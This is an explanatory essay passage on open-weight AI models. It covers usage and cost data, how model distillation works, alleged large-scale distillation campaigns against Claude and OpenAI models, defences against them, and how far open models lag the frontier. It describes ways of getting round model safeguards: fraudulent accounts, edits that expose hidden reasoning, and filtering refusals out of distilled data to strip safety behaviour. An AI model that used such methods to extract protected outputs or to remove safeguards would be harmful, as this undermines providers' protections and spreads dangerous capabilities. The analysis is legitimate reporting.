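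Competition between hosts helps keep the price of open-weight models low. Nagle and Yue wanted to know why customers didn't use these models more, given that they scored almost as well as closed models on benchmarks. They looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Switching would have saved these customers $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. When they scaled this up to the whole market, their preferred estimate of the savings was $24.8 billion a year, with a range of about $20 billion to $48 billion.

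Customers can have good reasons to forgo these savings. A closed model may make fewer errors on a company's own work, or the company may not want to rewrite and retest its software. Some customers distrust models from abroad. Nagle and Yue recognise these reasons and interpret the missed savings as the value customers implicitly place on them. The estimate for the whole market is much less certain than the one for OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of paid use.

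OpenRouter's customers have since moved towards open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put open-weight models' share at about a third of tokens by late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reported a share of 69.1% among models named in the data. At that share, open-weight models would have earned only about 26% of the revenue if the price gap were still the same as in 2025.

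These figures are much weaker evidence about AI use as a whole. OpenRouter's data leaves out ChatGPT and other subscription chatbots, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run models on their own computers. A developer comparing several open-weight models has much more reason to use a marketplace and pay its 5.5% fee than one who uses only Claude. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data partly because it favours models that lack an API elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform representative, but they work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in it. Tunguz, who is also a venture investor, says open models still handle only a fraction of all AI use.

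Still, token counts show patterns of use that don't appear in download counts. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen's, even though Qwen had far more downloads. Llama had the second-highest number of downloads, but by August 2025 none of its models were in OpenRouter's monthly top ten for open-weight models. By contrast, a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27% of the tokens in that top ten within about a month, without a similar rise in downloads.

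### Most derivatives find few users

A derivative is a model made by changing another one. When Longpre and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face hosted 1.88 million models, many of them derivatives. More than a million of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads.

Low-rank fine-tuning helps explain why people upload so many versions of existing models. A hobbyist can train an adapter on a few hundred examples and upload it the same day. The adapter may change how the model writes, but most of the ability still comes from the base model. Other uploads only convert a model to a different file format, which can be very useful but adds no new ability.

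Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out many format conversions, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024. The rise is good evidence that developers now prefer to start from Qwen, but it doesn't show how much they improve the models.

A derivative with few downloads may still be useful. A model that sorts one factory's repair requests may have a single user and save that user a lot of work. The most valuable derivatives may also be missing from the public counts, because companies have commercial reasons to keep them private. Composer 2, for example, doesn't appear in the counts.

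## Copying a model through its answers

A company that keeps its weights private, as Cursor does with Composer 2, still has to show customers the model's answers. A competitor can save those answers and train its own model on them. In this form of distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student.

Researchers have distilled models for about twenty years, mostly to make them smaller and cheaper to run. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face built in 2019 from Google's BERT language model, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original and kept 97% of its performance, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. As recently as October 2024, OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its API and explained how. AI companies now object when competitors distil their models without permission, often through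 fraudulent accounts.

### From a question to a training example

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small attempt to improve Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, using answers from OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, outlines what they did.

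Distillers start by choosing prompts that call for the ability they want to copy. For mathematical reasoning, they need hard problems, preferably with known answers. They send these to the teacher, save the replies and filter out duplicates, refusals and mistakes. The Shanghai team selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

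The team could reuse its examples without querying OpenAI again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of computing power, because they can use the result of one expensive query many times. The Shanghai researchers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

A teacher model can grade answers as well as write them. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate Claude's wording.

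### Learning from text or from probabilities

A language model generates each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. The finished text shows only which tokens the teacher picked, but someone who has the teacher's weights can also compute the probabilities.

With only text, a distiller trains the student to make the teacher's tokens as likely as possible. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* that is *T* tokens long, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

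$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *q<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the student, with weights *θ*, assigns to the teacher's token *y<sub>t</sub>*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Pre-training applies the same calculation to internet text.

If the distiller also has the teacher's probabilities *p*, the loss can cover every token *v* in the vocabulary *V*:

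$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This loss is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

Suppose the next word can be "so", "therefore" or "hence". The teacher gives these words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. If the teacher writes "so" and the student trains only on that text, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Training then pushes the student's score for "so" up with a strength of 0.6 and the other two scores down with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2. If the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities instead, the loss is about 0.09, and training pushes "so" up with a strength of only 0.2 and each of the others down with a strength of 0.1.

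Averaged over many sampled answers, the updates from training on the teacher's text match those from training on its full probabilities. The student therefore learns the same thing from text, but it needs more answers because the individual updates vary randomly.

An API usually returns only text. Some APIs add probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but a full list would require sending around a hundred thousand numbers for each token. Even the full list would be hard to use if the teacher and student models divided text into different tokens. Matching probabilities therefore works best when a developer has both models. DeepSeek did this when it trained V4 to match the predictions of its own specialist models, and anyone can do it with a teacher model they have downloaded.

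OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer show all of their models' reasoning. If a distiller has only the final answer to a hard problem, the student model learns to give that answer without learning the steps that lead to it.

### What the student learns

Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT seemed more capable than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on automatic tests of tasks that the training examples barely covered, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

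Distillation has worked much better since teacher models began to write out long chains of reasoning. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model improved far more by learning from R1's answers than through reinforcement learning alone. The model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after training on R1's 800,000 examples, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

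The outside reproductions of R1 suggest that much of this ability was already in the base model. The s1K-1.1 project reached 56.7% with only 1,000 examples, which is far too few to teach much mathematics but may be enough to teach a model to work slowly and check itself. This also helps reconcile the results with those from 2023, when the students were smaller and weaker and ChatGPT's short answers gave them little reasoning to copy. A student still can't learn a fact that appears in neither its training text nor the answers, so distillation probably transfers a method of solving problems more easily than broad knowledge.

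Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilled models in its own research gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers they were trained on contained little about those subjects. This is plausible if the models learn general reasoning, but Anthropic hasn't published the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

Distillation can easily strip out safeguards, because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, and a distiller has good reason to filter those out. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.ai, sought cyber abilities from leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight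 model so far. That assessment did not measure how much of the model's ability came from distillation.

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the same original model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal far more often. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it probably matters less to a company that distils a rival's closed model.

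### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. In a September report, Anthropic made further allegations, bringing the number of accused companies to seven.

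| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July | Reasoning, agent work, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use |
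| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million between May and July | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, grading and cyber abilities |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Improved versions of its own users' sessions |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | Conversations with Claude, bought from resellers |

The totals in the table cover periods too different for a ranking, and an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But distillation needs far fewer than 151 million examples. Even DeepSeek's February total, the smallest in the table, is about fourteen times the size of the Shanghai team's dataset.

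Anthropic says it identified who ran the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

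Outsiders cannot verify most of this. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. A provider normally sees only a customer's requests, not what the customer does with the answers. Anthropic may have seen more than usual, because it says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

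In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. This would give them real customers' requests with better answers than their own models could write. Xiaomi ran a free trial of one model, and Anthropic suspects it did so partly to gather these conversations.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed some customers' requests to Claude in secret and presented Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude, and their data was going to a company they hadn't chosen. One set of requests from DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

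OpenAI has made a narrower accusation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and links a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during two days in July, but gave no success rate and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

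There is better evidence that the weakness itself was real. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July and reported it to the companies. After that, their method stopped working.

### The US advisory and its dates

The US government took up the companies' complaints in 2026. In an April memo, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published a warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, called distillation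 the core of these companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some details in the agencies' account can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

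DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after mid-2025, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

The error matters because the agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the models on the list, only the older GPT-4 versions could have contributed to V3. DeepSeek has since said in a revised R1 paper that V3's pre-training text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that the company didn't add such answers on purpose. The original models may therefore have learned something from OpenAI, but the advisory doesn't establish how much, or that DeepSeek intended it.

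The agencies' claims about Moonshot are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, writing two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it attributes the Fable attempt it describes to Zhipu. The agencies may have had other sources. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released that model's weights publicly.

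### Published evidence and China's reply

Reuters reporters found firmer evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that they use fraud to do it. The reporters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In these, the developers themselves often named the model they had distilled. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans that GPT-4o had generated for coordinating AI agents.

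Eight Chinese government agencies included support for distillation in a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing. The Straits Times notes that such documents don't tell companies to distil American models, and that distillation isn't illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so much of the dispute is about breach of contract and whether covertly collecting answers on a large scale is intellectual property theft.

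China's embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as an excuse to restrict Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the ministry's response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, and complained that the agencies had given no evidence. In private, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

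Some critics outside China also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. This is a fair reason to question Anthropic's standing to complain, but it isn't evidence about whether the companies made the accounts.

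### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models caught up?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a serious threat but also lists smuggled chips and rented foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power.

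The reported amounts of distilled data are far too small to replace pre-training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, more than a hundred times as many.

In post-training, by contrast, a small set of good examples can have a large effect. Developers now get a growing share of their improvements at this stage, so distillation could matter a great deal even if it isn't most of the work of building a model. It might also save a company from finding out for itself which kinds of tasks and answers help.

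Chinese developers also contribute their own ideas, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. Capability can also flow back to American companies. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's ability may have passed through Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's Composer 2. To measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation, its developer would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models and publish both results, which Chinese companies now have little reason to do.

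### Defences and who pays for them

Providers look for distillation by studying many accounts together. One request for careful data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts can be a sign of distillation. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often used. It can also ask users it suspects to prove their identity. These checks require honest users to hand over more personal information and may make it harder for students and small start-ups to get access.

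Hiding the reasoning makes the answers less useful for training, but it also makes them harder for ordinary customers to check. A programmer who gets a strange answer may have only a summary of how the model reached it. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains protected reasoning. Distillers used such edits to expose the reasoning, but some developers edit conversations for legitimate reasons, such as removing outdated material.

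The three US agencies also recommend that providers alter answers slightly when they suspect distillation. According to Techzine, Fable 5 already hides how it reached an answer and gives deliberately unhelpful responses in such cases. A distiller that doesn't notice may waste money training on bad data. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected may not notice either and could rely on a worse answer, whereas after a refusal they would at least know that something had gone wrong.

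Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Even a rate that low can affect many people. If the rate applies to individual requests and one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, then out of a million requests the system would correctly block at most 1,000 and could wrongly block almost as many. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic may charge for blocked requests, including legitimate ones. Anthropic bears some of the cost too, since it says it has turned away significant revenue.

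The 90% to 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect. The exchanges that remain could also be enough to train on. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A 90% cut would leave about 300,000 a day, and at one example per exchange, a company could match R1's 800,000 examples in three days. After a 99% cut, it would need about four weeks.

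Distillers can also switch to another teacher. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. In October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express (*DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). IBTimes UK says that Anthropic's tighter defences reportedly pushed them towards OpenAI. These reports rest on anonymous sources, but distillers do have reason to choose less protected models. One company's defences may therefore reduce distillation of its own models without reducing distillation overall.

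The main argument for sharing intelligence is that providers can then recognise a campaign that has spread its requests across several services. OpenAI passed its findings to the government and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. Providers also learn more about one another's customers through this sharing, and some of those customers will be innocent.

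Resellers and other intermediaries save their users' exchanges with Claude and sell them, sometimes without the users' knowledge. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. Each user may have asked ordinary questions for ordinary reasons, so the provider has little to detect in their requests, and the company that buys the transcripts never needs an account with the provider.

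## How long a lead lasts, and what that does to the pace of progress

Distillation, published methods and downloaded weights help other developers catch up with whoever reaches a new capability first. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its first appearance in a follower's. Most estimates for open-weight models in 2026 are between three and eight months. The estimates vary because researchers test different skills and use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

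### How Epoch AI dates the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the lag on a given day, its researchers take the best open-weight model released by then and look for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and the headline figure is the average over all the days.

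Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, had scored 153.5. Going by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day of its release. If nobody released a better open-weight model, the lag would grow to six months by late May. Measuring the lag only on release days leaves out this growth between releases and gives a shorter lag.

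The scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average from 1 January to 28 May 2026. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

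The 5% rule favors open-weight models, because it treats two models as level unless there is strong evidence that one is better. The researchers also measured the gap in points, which doesn't depend on the rule, and found an average of 8 (90% range: 7 to 11). They compare this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of how much frontier progress separates open models from closed ones.

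From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months, or about 7 points. Epoch AI compared those 7 points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 edition of the index, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The scale has evidently changed, so the rise from 7 to 8 points means little. The rise from three months to four may be real, but changing the rule changes the result by more than one month.

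### Other measurements

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking skills. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer model, made by Zhipu. Barry used a cyber-skills version of the Epoch index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier frontier models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

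| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and maths | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science and maths | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
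| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | 177 days |

The lag depends partly on how long the task is. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require ten years of cybersecurity experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is a little over two months older than Opus 4.6.

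This may mean that open-weight models are further behind on long jobs than on short ones. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so a lag of 4 to 7 months was a clear improvement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a gap that narrowed over two years, to 4 to 8 months according to external data. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July result didn't show whether open-weight models would match them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest frontier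 models in early cyber tests. Together with Barry's figure for GLM-5.3, this suggests that the gap had stopped narrowing, at least for cyber ability, though the two sets of tests aren't directly comparable.

### Why public scores can hide part of the gap

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it looked about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and kept one of them private. That test was PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

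| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public maths problems) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Developers can train on questions like those in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their public benchmark scores. Easy tests are a separate problem, because if every good model scores over 90% in maths, the test has little room to show that one is much better than another.

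CAISI reduces the second problem with a statistical method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives hard tasks more influence over the comparison between strong models. CAISI puts abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

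Test conditions can also make an open-weight model look worse than it is. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use the prompt Zhipu recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These effects are probably too small to shrink an eight-month lead to two months.

Benchmarks also miss models that the public can't use. A company may work with a model internally for months before it releases it, if it ever does, and Epoch AI can only include models with enough public scores. The lag between two developers is

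$$\text{developer lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

where each delay is the time between having a capability and releasing it. If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months before release while the follower waits one, the follower is really six months behind.

Developers of open-weight models also delay publishing their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Such delays have generally grown, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. A company can therefore keep up with the frontier while its published weights fall behind.

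The lag can also be short even when the difference in ability is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. If the leaders improve sharply just after a follower matches their previous model, the lag in days is still short, but the gap in ability is large.

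Many users care more about whether a model is good enough for their work than about either number. RedMonk uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one standard for "good enough", and thinks open-weight models met it by April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

### What falling costs do

A follower that copied nobody would still catch up in time, because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what this does to leaders and followers. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training and gets performance

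$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function *f<sub>h</sub>* gives the number of computing operations a sum of money buys, and improves when chips provide more operations per dollar. The function *f<sub>a</sub>* gives the performance those operations produce, and improves when researchers find better training methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also give every developer better performance for the same spending, which is the performance effect.

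Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold each year.

| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | What $100 million buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

The middle column shows the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect. After two years, a company with $11 million can train today's best model, but the large investor can train one that would cost $900 million today.

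If the cost is *C* now and falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with a budget of *B* has to wait

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. With *C* = $100 million and *g* = 3, a company with $10 million waits 2.1 years and a group with $1 million waits 4.2. If all budgets stay the same, the company is always 2.1 years behind, however cheap training becomes.

In practice, leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors doubled their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the leader in the example would be spending $400 million after four years, and a company still spending $10 million would need 3.4 years to match the leader's latest model.

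The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Software that recognises handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spends more now gains almost nothing, and rivals that spend less can catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, beating an opponent by a little can be worth a great deal. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building a model into office software that people already use.

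### How fast costs fall

Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but published figures imply quite different rates. The first four rows below come from Pilz and colleagues. The GPT-4 row compares Epoch AI's estimates of the computation that went into two models, and the last row uses the NanoGPT speedrun records that METR reviewed. The yearly rates are calculated from the reported changes.

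| What got cheaper | Reported change | Implied fall per year | Includes cheaper chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier with 93% accuracy | From over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold | Yes |
| Matching AlexNet, an early image classifier | 97.7% less computation from 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | No |
| An image classifier with 93% accuracy | Computation halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022 | 2.5-fold | No |
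| Matching GPT-3 | A tenth of $4.6 million after two years, according to the company Mosaic | 3.2-fold | Yes |
| Matching GPT-4 | 6.4 times less computation for DeepSeek-V3, 21 months later | At least 2.8-fold | No |
| Training a small language model in the speedrun | 31 times faster in 22 months | 6.5-fold | No |

Some of the estimates cover only better methods, while others also include cheaper chips. Machine-learning chips have doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. If methods also improve 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a given capability falls about 3.6-fold a year. With the slower estimate of 1.7-fold for methods, it falls 2.4-fold. After four years, the $100 million capability would cost about $600,000 at the faster rate and $3 million at the slower one.

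The speedrun is much faster than the rest, probably because dozens of people were optimising one small model for one fixed target. Some of their tricks won't work on large models. The GPT-4 estimate understates the saving in computation, since DeepSeek-V3 scores 7 points higher than the original GPT-4 on the Epoch index and merely matching GPT-4 would have taken less. But V3's training text contained answers from OpenAI's models, so better methods may not explain the whole saving.

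None of these figures covers failed experiments, salaries or the cost of running the model afterwards. Running costs have also fallen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

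Companies with closed models also sell cheap ones, so this isn't purely an effect of open weights. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two.

### Why followers are faster than costs predict

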